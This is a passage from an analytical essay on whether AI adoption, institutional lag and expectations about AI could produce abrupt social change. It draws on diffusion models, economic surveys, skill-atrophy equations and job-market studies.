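The pandemic was closer to an experiment on a whole economy. By 2019, office workers commonly had video calls, shared documents and fast internet at home. According to figures from the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked about 7 per cent of paid full days from home that year. The share passed 60 per cent in the spring of 2020. By mid-2023 it had fallen to about 28 per cent, four times the 2019 level.

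After offices reopened, the share of work done from home settled between its earlier level of about 7 per cent and its high of about 60. This suggests that working from home was worse for some jobs, while in others people had only been waiting for one another to switch. Somebody who works from home while all their colleagues are in the office misses conversations and perhaps promotions, and a consultant who offers video calls may lose clients to one who visits. These disadvantages shrink when everybody switches at once.

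The increase may also have lasted because firms had bought equipment, staff had learned to use it, and software companies had improved their products. The technology therefore changed somewhat, but it didn't become eight times better in two months.

The shift to remote work doesn't fit sense (b), because a pandemic and government orders are not a small cause, and the change emptied many offices without replacing courts or governments. It is better evidence that a capability can go largely unused until people adopt it together. This is relevant to how much adoption alone could change if AI stopped improving.

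### Why a cascade ends

A cascade has to stop because it runs out of people. In Granovetter's simple model, nobody leaves the riot, so the number of rioters never falls, and it can't exceed the size of the crowd. A crowd of 100 must settle within 100 rounds. Ord's theorem requires unlimited gains, so a cascade cannot have a finite-time singularity, however fast the rounds go.

While it lasts, however, a cascade can look like a singularity. From the fifth round to the tenth, the riot with a standard deviation of 13 closely follows the hyperbola 49 / (11.1 − t), where t is the round, which has the same form as the doomsday formula for world population.

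| Round | Rioters | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 23 | 23 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 11 | 94 | 490 |
| 12 | 100 | – |

Somebody who fitted the curve after ten rounds would predict an infinite riot just after round 11. A riot can't be infinite, but the predicted date of the upheaval is almost right. So a hyperbola in social data may be a sign that a jump is coming, even though the curve must eventually fail. The curve can't show how large the jump will be, because its formula doesn't include the size of the crowd.

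### Can one cascade set off another?

Change could continue for longer if each cascade started the next, as seemed to happen in 1989. During the Czechoslovak revolution, the historian Timothy Garton Ash remarked that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. If the durations kept shrinking this fast, they would satisfy Ord's Zeno condition. But the sequence soon ended because Eastern Europe had only a few communist governments.

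The speed helped the chain continue. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and send in the army. This is a small instance of sense (c), because the people who could have stopped the change failed to decide in time.

A successful cascade can also make the next one harder to start. Shamaileh (2019) argues in *Never out of Now* that the Arab Spring may have reduced open dissent in some countries. One plausible reason is that people who disliked their government but feared what might replace it had less reason to complain once a revolution looked possible. Kuran adds that revolutionaries who have seen a government's support vanish in weeks tend to repress their own opponents, including people who fought beside them, to keep the same thing from happening again.

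The length of a chain depends on how often one cascade triggers another. If each has a probability p of setting off exactly one more, the average chain contains 1/(1 − p) cascades, which is two if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9. If each cascade sets off more than one other on average, the chain could spread until few institutions were still ready to tip. It is hard to estimate p reliably from history because historians write mostly about the upheavals that spread.

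In the known chain reactions, change mostly spread among institutions of the same kind. Governments fell after other governments, and in 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank led depositors to run on other banks. When change reached a different domain, it was often because people deliberately made it happen. East Germany's new currency came from a treaty between two governments. Deliberate decisions can also stop a chain reaction. Two days after closing Silicon Valley Bank, the American authorities guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. One more large bank failed that spring, but there was no general run.

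## How much could adoption alone change if AI stopped improving?

Suppose AI had stopped improving at the end of 2026, but people kept adopting the systems they already had and writing ordinary software around them. This is unlikely, since companies are still training new models, but it is a useful test because growth in capability could not explain any upheaval that followed. The next decade could still be turbulent. The shift to remote work in 2020 showed that people can leave a capability largely unused for years and then adopt it within weeks.

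### How fast a technology spreads

The standard model of adoption comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. Those remaining adopt for their own reasons or because of advertising at a rate p, and by copying earlier adopters at a rate qF, which rises as adoption spreads.

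Later studies of consumer products found average values of about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about 6.2. At that point 46 per cent of eventual adopters have the product, and another 11 per cent are joining each year. The share reaches 90 per cent after about 12 years. If people copied one another twice as readily (q = 0.76), adoption would peak after 4.1 years and reach 90 per cent after 7. With no copying, reaching 90 per cent would take 77 years.

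Imitation therefore speeds up adoption greatly, but it can't produce a singularity in sense (a), where a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. F can't exceed 1, and its percentage growth rate falls from the first day, whereas in hyperbolic growth that rate keeps rising. A threshold cascade can be much more abrupt than Bass's curve, because nearly everyone may be waiting for somebody else to go first, but it also has to stop once everyone has adopted.

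Measured by the share of firms using it, AI adoption is already well advanced. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. AI News reported that the share in Britain rose from 61 to 71 per cent during 2025. Across the four countries, 75 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within three years, according to NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*. If those expectations are right, few more firms will adopt it in that time.

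But the same executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, and a quarter of them didn't use it at all. In Bass's equation, a firm becomes an adopter the first time it uses a product, however little it does with it. If AI stopped improving, most of the remaining change would have to come from existing users giving AI more of their work.

### Why the benefits come later

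The best-known example of a technology being used before it has much effect is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory as it was.

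The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. All this required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s. (Motors and power stations also improved over those forty years, so reorganisation doesn't explain the whole delay.)

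Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have shown how reorganising work can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day, and the firm moves 10 of them to redesigning the workshop. Output falls to 90 chairs, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the statistics don't count the new design as output. If the redesign then lets 100 workers make 120 chairs, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the true improvement is 20 per cent.

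*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that many economists were already explaining AI's small economic effect in a similar way. But this explanation can be used to excuse any missing benefit, because a firm at the bottom of its J-curve looks much like a firm whose AI isn't much use. Evidence of costly reorganisation would help to tell them apart, and executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week have probably not reorganised much.

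Suppose the benefits do arrive, and AI that no longer improves eventually raises output per worker by a fraction g. Once a share F of that gain has arrived, output per worker is 1 + gF times its original level. The table gives rough estimates of the extra growth when adoption is fastest, for three speeds of adoption. The slowest is an S-shaped curve with the pace of factory electrification, which reached 5 per cent in 1900 and 50 per cent in 1920.

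| Eventual gain | Pace of electric motors | Bass curve, q = 0.38 | Bass curve, q = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.4 per cent a year | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 per cent | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 per cent | 2.5 | 7.6 | 13.9 |

At the usual American growth rate of 2 per cent a year, output per worker takes about 35 years to double. If today's AI could eventually double it, and the gains spread as fast as an ordinary consumer product, most of the increase would come within a decade. Growth would be much faster than usual during that time, then return to its usual rate. If AI could raise output per worker by only 10 per cent, and the gains spread as slowly as electric motors did, people might never notice the effect in the statistics.

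### What firms and statistics showed by late 2026

So far the evidence looks more like the top left of that table. ITPro reported that 90 per cent of executives in the survey saw no effect from AI on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent saw none on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of firms saw no effect on either. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. But employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

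These are executives' impressions, and executives could easily miss a 1 per cent rise in sales per employee caused by AI. The survey also came out early in 2026 and asked about the previous three years, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. It is good evidence that firms were slow to turn earlier AI into results, but it gives little evidence of how much they could eventually get from the AI of late 2026.

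More recent national figures show ordinary growth. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the past two years. This figure can't measure how productivity would have grown without AI, but an effect as large as those at the bottom of the table would be hard to miss.

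### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed argument that adoption will stay slow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. After a research team invents a method, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later steps.

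They give air traffic control as an example of how long the last step can take. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

If institutions are what limits the speed of change, a freeze in AI capabilities would make little difference at first, because organisations would spend years catching up with existing systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if only current capabilities spread. For instance, few observers had expected AI companions to become so popular, and many had wrongly expected AI to manipulate elections.

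In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless and until something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. A freeze in AI capabilities rules that out, so their argument should be strongest in that case.

Software is a good place to test how much adoption alone could change, because programmers have adopted AI very quickly and face few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases of finished software. They attribute the gap to the fact that AI has mostly sped up writing code, while engineers also have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

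Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9 and 61 per cent of their time writing code. If AI made that part instantaneous and nothing else changed, they would work between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. A 30 per cent increase in releases corresponds to spending about 23 per cent less time on each one, well within the range of 9 to 61 per cent.

The effect on jobs has so far been modest too. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, according to Federal Reserve economists, employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Firms seem to be hiring less rather than replacing current workers with AI, although some have cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later.

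Some projects have gone much faster. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. In November the newsletter Engineer's Codex reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its own coding agent, as more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and thought the rebuild would once have taken a team a year or two.

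These projects fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they might seem to. When engineers rewrite a program, the old version already shows most of what the new one should do, and they can easily check much of the new one's output by running the two side by side. Much office work may be similar, such as moving records from an old system to a new one. But a hospital that rewrote its software in 11 days would still need much longer to train its staff and satisfy its regulators.

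Google's agents reportedly built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, but this demonstration is harder to judge. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Whoever wrote the prompt had probably already made many of the decisions. The agents could also have drawn on public examples, since students often build simple operating systems as coursework.

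### Fast users and slow institutions

Some critics accept that AI spreads slowly through the economy but doubt that this makes it a normal technology. *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview by the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2026), raises the simple objection that a technology on the scale of electricity is rather abnormal even if it takes decades to spread. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, bases his objection mainly on recursive self-improvement, which could not happen if AI stopped improving.

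The journalist Derek Thompson raises an objection that would still apply if AI stopped improving. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees that AI's effect on jobs has been normal, but he thinks its risks are abnormal, particularly in cyberattacks and biology. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that society should build up its defences instead of restricting what companies may release. They also conceded that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

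This concession seems to apply to more than attackers. Anyone who acts alone can adopt AI in an afternoon, while the institution that has to respond may need years. The court from an earlier section, for example, can decide 100 cases a month and receives 90. If AI made claims so easy to draft that an eighth more people sued, the court would receive about 101 cases a month and start to fall behind. The judges could use the same AI as the litigants, but someone would first have to decide what judges may use it for.

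That is a small example of sense (c), in which change outruns collective decisions. It needs no improvement in AI, and the same mismatch could affect university admissions, job applications and public consultations at about the same time. But the number of extra claims levels off once everyone who wants AI has it. The backlog then grows by about the same amount each month. A reform that took five years would come late but still work, so this falls short of a singularity.

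The argument that institutions limit the speed of change also has a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can choose, through norms, law and policy, to remain accountable for what AI produces, but people can also reverse that choice. A firm that stopped checking its AI's work might undercut its competitors, who might then feel they had to stop checking too. Today's AI still makes enough mistakes to hurt such firms, and it would keep making them if it stopped improving, which is a reason to expect most firms to keep checking. Where mistakes do firms little harm, though, checking could disappear quite suddenly.

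### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that both sides of this debate neglect society. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he compares large language models with markets and bureaucracies, all of which are arrangements for processing more information than any person could. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, and a bureaucracy sorts people's lives into categories that officials can act on. A language model does something similar with the written record of human culture.

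Farrell builds on Cosma Shalizi's claim that the singularity already happened, in the Industrial Revolution. He drops Shalizi's end date of 1918 and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, with AI as its latest stage. It is slow because people have to reorganise society around each new technology, and they fight over who will benefit. On this view, very large social shocks don't require superintelligence, since markets and bureaucracies caused them without being intelligent. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who expect advanced AI simply to dissolve human institutions.

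Job applications are an example of how this might work. When a cover letter takes an evening to write, an employer can take it as a sign that the applicant is interested. Once everyone can produce a good one in a minute, the employer learns almost nothing from it, even if every letter is excellent. The employer then has to find another way to choose, perhaps through personal contacts, which would favour different people. This only requires AI to make writing quick and easy, which it had already done well before late 2026.

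Farrell's comparison is more useful for finding effects like this than for predicting their size. He admits that social scientists aren't ready to predict what will happen as AI combines with markets, bureaucracies and democracy. And a transformation that has lasted two centuries is even harder to call abrupt than the Industrial Revolution alone.

Surveillance is a better candidate for sudden change, because it may need only one adopter, the government. Citizens don't have to adopt anything, so Bass's curve doesn't apply. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, and even they could not read everything. A government could now have language models read the messages of a whole population. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that widespread surveillance was already possible with enough money, and that whether it permanently weakens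 dissent depends more on politics than on technology. If a narrowly won election or a coup brought to power a government intent on such surveillance, that small cause could remake the country's institutions, as sense (b) requires, even without better AI. The result might be very stable, because people who fear their messages are being read are less likely to start a revolt.

### Could reliance on AI pass a point of no return?

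Adoption might also change people in ways that are hard to undo. If they stop practising a skill because AI does the work, they may lose the skill and then need the AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this positive feedback into two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. In the first equation, people learn by doing the work they haven't delegated, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more if the AI's capability K exceeds their own and if others are delegating. The small number ε lets people relearn a skill from almost nothing. K is constant, so the model describes AI that has stopped improving.

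Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with some randomness. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 with other settings. By comparing AI systems' test scores with those of human experts, they estimated K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the model were right, society would have crossed the threshold before the freeze began, and stopping AI's improvement would not prevent the collapse.

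The rate of forgetting, β, comes from data. For example, 19 experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine the bowel found 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it, which gives a β of 0.02 a week. But one number fitted to one measurement will always match it. Another figure in the paper comes from students who used GPT-4 and then scored 17 per cent lower than others on an exam without it. Those students may have learned less in the first place, rather than forgotten what they knew.

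The threshold comes from the equations. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, and it matched them well, but they substituted internet use for D. That leaves out the second equation, which describes the decision to delegate, and the collapse depends on both equations acting together. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of a threshold.

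The claim that the loss is practically irreversible looks weaker still. The paper gives the time needed to relearn as roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α with its value of ε. But if everyone stops delegating, the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and learning speeds up as skill returns. People who start with no skill then recover half of the maximum after about 4.6/α, more than twenty times sooner. In the paper's own simulations, making ε 25 times smaller lengthened recovery only 2.8 times, rather than the 25 times that 1/(αε) implies. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating, which they could decide to stop doing.

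Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a deeper trap, in which skill may not return even after people stop using AI. The skill here is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, z, which people maintain by exploring and experimenting:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

AI reduces the amount of exploration, s. The important number is the exponent γ, which is unrelated to the γ in the previous model. Battu assumes that γ is above 1, meaning that people who have lost most of their ability rebuild it disproportionately slowly, for example because they no longer have mentors.

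With Battu's illustrative numbers, ability settles at 0.95 if nobody uses AI and at 0.71 if AI use is half of its maximum. Above 58 per cent of the maximum, the only stable level is zero. If people then give up AI completely, their ability recovers only if it is still above about 0.05, so even in this model they would have to lose almost all of it before giving up AI failed to help. If they only cut their use to half of the maximum, their ability recovers only if it is still above about 0.29.

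None of these numbers comes from measurements, and the trap depends on the assumption about γ. If γ is 1 and people explore enough, ability recovers from any level above zero. Battu also shows that the result reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for example by offering competing explanations for them to test. The same experiment with students provides some evidence that design matters in this way, because a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss in exam scores.

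The average person is probably far from either trap, since even the executives in the 2026 survey spent little of their week with AI. Students and programmers may be much closer. Researchers could test whether a point of no return exists by giving people different histories of AI use, bringing them all to the same level and then testing them on new problems without AI. Nobody seems to have done this yet over the years that a real loss of skill would probably take.

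Dependence alone isn't a social singularity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that losing electricity now would probably kill a great many people, yet society came to depend on it gradually and copes well enough with that dependence. The danger is that the supply could stop. If a country had handed over its tax collection or hospital scheduling to a few AI systems, and the staff who did the work had retired, a faulty update or a trade dispute could suddenly shut down institutions that had seemed sound.

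## Can the expectation of advanced AI transform society before the AI exists?

Fear alone can bring down a sound bank within days, and expectations about AI might do comparable damage to a job market or a stock exchange. Sense (d) of "social singularity" goes further: people's responses to the expected arrival of superhuman AI could become strong enough to redirect AI itself. Employers and investors seem to act on forecasts about AI, but it is much harder to show that the forecasts caused their actions, because existing AI or the ordinary business cycle might have had the same effect.

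### From a belief to a changed technology

Jedlička begins with W. I. and Dorothy Thomas's principle, known in sociology as the Thomas theorem, that a situation people believe to be real has real consequences because they act on the belief. How people treat AI therefore depends on what they think it will do to them, whether or not they are right. Merton's bank run is one example. Another is performativity, in which an economic theory helps to create what it describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a 1973 formula for pricing stock options. Market prices at first differed considerably from the formula's prices, but traders used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their trades pushed market prices closer to the formula's.

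The next step of the argument is that a shared account of what is happening organises people by giving them a goal, an identity and somebody to blame. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers tried to bring it about while his opponents organised to prevent it. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence to it. He adds that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. A company that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway could therefore strengthen the opposition to AI.

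Finally, organised people change the technology's path. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Such decisions can last a very long time. For example, the British Parliament set the track width for most new railways in 1846. Early choices about how to build and govern AI might be equally hard to reverse.

These examples support the steps separately, but none of them shows the whole sequence. Factories already existed when Marx wrote about them, and railways already existed when Parliament chose a gauge. The Manhattan Project, which Jedlička mentions for a different reason, is a better precedent. In 1939 physicists warned the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one first, and Germany never came close. This was an anticipatory response, meaning action taken because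 people expect a development that hasn't happened yet, and it greatly changed the path of a technology. But the project was secret, and most of the people working on it didn't know its purpose, so the response caused no social upheaval until the bomb existed.

Jedlička doesn't say how to measure a response, how strong it must be to count as a social singularity, or when that would happen. He expects the mechanisms to work over years or decades, and differently in the United States, Europe and China. An uprising might stop AI, or suppressing the uprising might entrench the existing order. Almost any future would fit this account, so it is hard to refute. Jedlička acknowledges that it isn't a complete predictive model, and offers it as a way to widen the range of scenarios people consider.

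Testing sense (d) requires comparing people who have the same AI but different expectations, which he doesn't do. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake a response to existing AI for anticipation. An opinion piece in Insights, a magazine of the Uniting Church in Australia, suggests that society may have crossed a "cultural singularity", because governments are rewriting laws and universities are redesigning their assessments. But universities have a simpler reason to do so, which is that students already use AI to write essays.

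### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

A simple equation shows how much difference an expectation can make:

y = a + bf

Here f is the percentage of junior office jobs that employers expect AI to eliminate over the next few years, and y is the percentage that actually disappear. The number a is the percentage that would disappear if employers expected AI to eliminate none, and b measures how strongly employers act on the forecast.

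Suppose AI by itself would eliminate 5 per cent of jobs (a = 5), and each percentage point of expected losses eliminates another 0.6 points (b = 0.6) because employers stop hiring for some of the jobs they expect to lose. If employers expect to lose 20 per cent of jobs, 17 per cent disappear. If they then expect to lose 17 per cent, about 15 per cent disappear. As expectations keep adjusting, the losses settle at a/(1 − b), which is 12.5 per cent. A published forecast of 12.5 per cent would be exactly right, although AI by itself would have eliminated only 5 per cent.

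If b is 1 or more, losses keep growing until no junior jobs are left. For example, if a is 5, b is 1.2 and employers start out expecting no losses, losses reach 5 per cent in the first round, 11 in the second and 18 in the third, and all junior jobs are gone by the ninth.

If b is negative, the forecast is self-defeating. Suppose that 40 per cent of the jobs would disappear if there were no warning, but that governments and unions do more to protect jobs the worse the forecast is, so that y = 40 − 0.8f. If a forecaster announces 40 per cent, 8 per cent will disappear. Only a forecast of about 22 per cent would come true.

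In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed, in a paper on election polls, that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a prediction can in principle find one that stays correct after publication. This holds if a small change in the forecast always produces a small change in behaviour, which may not be true near a tipping point. Suppose that any forecast of losses below 30 per cent leaves people unconcerned and leads to losses of 40 per cent, while any higher forecast provokes a ban that limits losses to 5 per cent. Every published forecast would then be wrong, even though the AI is the same in both cases.

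A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. In the 1990s experts warned that many computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900, and companies and governments spent heavily to fix their software. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, and people still disagree about how much the repairs achieved. The response was enormous, but programmers carried it out mostly as routine maintenance, so a self-defeating forecast doesn't have to disrupt society.

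The subject of the forecast also matters for sense (d). Employers who stop hiring juniors can make a forecast of job losses come true without making AI more capable. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive could be self-fulfilling only if it led people to build the AI sooner, for instance because investors paid for more computing power.

### Does excitement about AI have a date?

Pedersen's essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is the boldest attempt to put a date on the social response. It uses five measures:

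- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous 12 months
- the share of code that AI writes, based on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot

Pedersen rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, and fitted this curve:

x(t) = k / (tₛ − t) + c

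The curve goes to infinity at the date tₛ, as the doomsday formula for world population does, while k and c adjust its size and height for each measure. Pedersen tried many dates and measured the fit at each. The fit keeps improving with later dates if a measure follows a straight line, but is best at a particular date if the measure bends upwards. Only the count of papers had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen concluded that the machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating, and that social disruption was arriving ahead of the technology.

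The date therefore depends on one series, as Pedersen acknowledges. When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had no influence on it.

A more serious fault, which the essay doesn't mention, is that finding a best-fitting singularity date does not show that growth is hyperbolic. A quantity that doubles every year, with readings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, is growing exponentially, yet Pedersen's curve fits these readings best with a singularity about 1.6 years after the last one. That fit accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation, compared with 87 per cent for a straight line. The method can distinguish a curve from a straight line, but it will produce a singularity date for almost any upward curve.

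The number of papers could easily rise ever faster for ordinary reasons. Suppose that the number of AI papers grows by 40 per cent a year because the field is expanding, and the share that discuss emergence also grows by 40 per cent a year because the word is in fashion. The number of AI papers discussing emergence then grows by 96 per cent a year, almost the doubling in the example. Pedersen would at least have had to divide by the total number of papers to measure excitement rather than the size of the field. Many researchers also adopted the word after 2022 for abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Their papers describe systems that already exist, so a rising count might follow progress in AI rather than anticipate it. Pedersen concedes that it isn't clear which of these is happening.

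The evidence that machines are improving at a constant rate is no better. Pedersen concedes that the exam scores are levelling off near their maximum, and that the Copilot series has only two data points, so the curve can fit them perfectly whatever date is chosen. But the essay also takes the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, without doing the same for the paper count. The contrast between steadily improving machines and excited people therefore comes partly from the choice of scale.

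Even if the count of papers really did follow a hyperbola, that would show only that researchers were writing faster and faster about one topic, not that parliaments or employers were losing the ability to make decisions. Pedersen relies on a separate list of events for that claim, and the job cuts are the most relevant of these to sense (d).

### Cutting jobs for what AI might do

According to Pedersen, a Harvard Business Review article found that companies were cutting jobs because of AI's potential rather than its performance. If so, people are already losing their jobs because of what employers expect AI to do.

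A global survey of chief executives by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, described in Tom's Hardware's *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs*, found a similar gap between action and results. The share of companies reducing junior roles because of automation rose from 17 to 43 per cent in a year. Yet only 27 per cent of the executives said returns on their AI investments had met or exceeded expectations, down from 38 per cent the year before, and more than half couldn't yet tell whether AI was delivering the expected productivity gains. If these figures cover the same companies, at least 16 per cent were reducing junior roles without getting the returns they expected. Some of those companies may still have gained something from AI, so this doesn't prove that they acted on hope alone.

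NDTV's *99% Of CEOs Expect Job Cuts Due To AI* takes its figure from a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, which asked whether AI would lead to at least some job losses within two years. An executive who expected to lose one post in a thousand could say yes, so the figure doesn't show that executives expect large cuts. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7 per cent over three years. NDTV also reports that Sam Altman told a conference that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs by then than he had expected.

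The main rival explanation is that executives use AI as an excuse. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or wants to move work abroad, may look better to investors if it says it is preparing for the future. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that some of the year's largest layoffs so far, including 14,000 at Amazon, seemed to come from trimming excess staff at growing companies. Executives know their own reasons better than any outsider, but they also have an incentive to make those reasons sound good. Their answers strongly suggest that anticipation of AI contributed to the layoffs, but do not show how many of the jobs would have survived if nobody had expected much from AI.

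The number of layoffs attributed to AI is also small. Pedersen cites 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025, of which companies attributed just over 55,000, or about 5 per cent, to AI. Even if companies made all of those cuts in anticipation of future AI, they would be far too few to count as a social discontinuity.

Companies that cut jobs because they expect AI to raise productivity may also get less productivity from it. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80 per cent of the companies surveyed had cut jobs, with no correlation between the cuts and higher returns. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) offer a possible reason. They analysed millions of employee reviews together with companies' layoffs and AI investments, and found that job cuts worsen employees' attitude to AI. That attitude is one of the strongest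 predictors of whether a company that uses AI becomes more productive.

### The workers nobody hired

Expectations could affect hiring more than layoffs, because new employees take time to pay for themselves. If a graduate costs a firm $30,000 more than they produce in the first year, then produces $15,000 a year more than they cost, the firm breaks even after three years. An employer who expects software to take over the job in two years would expect to lose money by hiring the graduate, even if the software can't do any of the work today. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, the chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, says that employers who expect to automate a job soon see little reason to train somebody for it.

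The reasoning could also be self-fulfilling. If firms stop training juniors, they will have fewer experienced workers in ten years and may then need AI for work that people could otherwise have done.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Levanon's institute and the group RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people whom employers never hired.

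The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the faster growth of 2015–2019 for a similar group of industries and got a gap of about 3 million jobs. A trend line shows how many jobs there would have been if nothing had changed, but much changed after 2019. The November report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the gap.

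The timing also makes it unlikely that AI, or expectations about it, started the decline. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in these industries to late 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. Expectations about AI could still explain why the decline lasted.

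*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It followed 5,414 multinational firms that stored their code on GitHub, which launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. Firms could adopt Copilot most easily at their next contract review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late was largely luck. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 per cent lower. Raymond and Dillon estimate that firms that adopted Copilot because of the review cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent, from about 55 people to 39. They did not lay off more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while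 hiring of experienced ones held steady.

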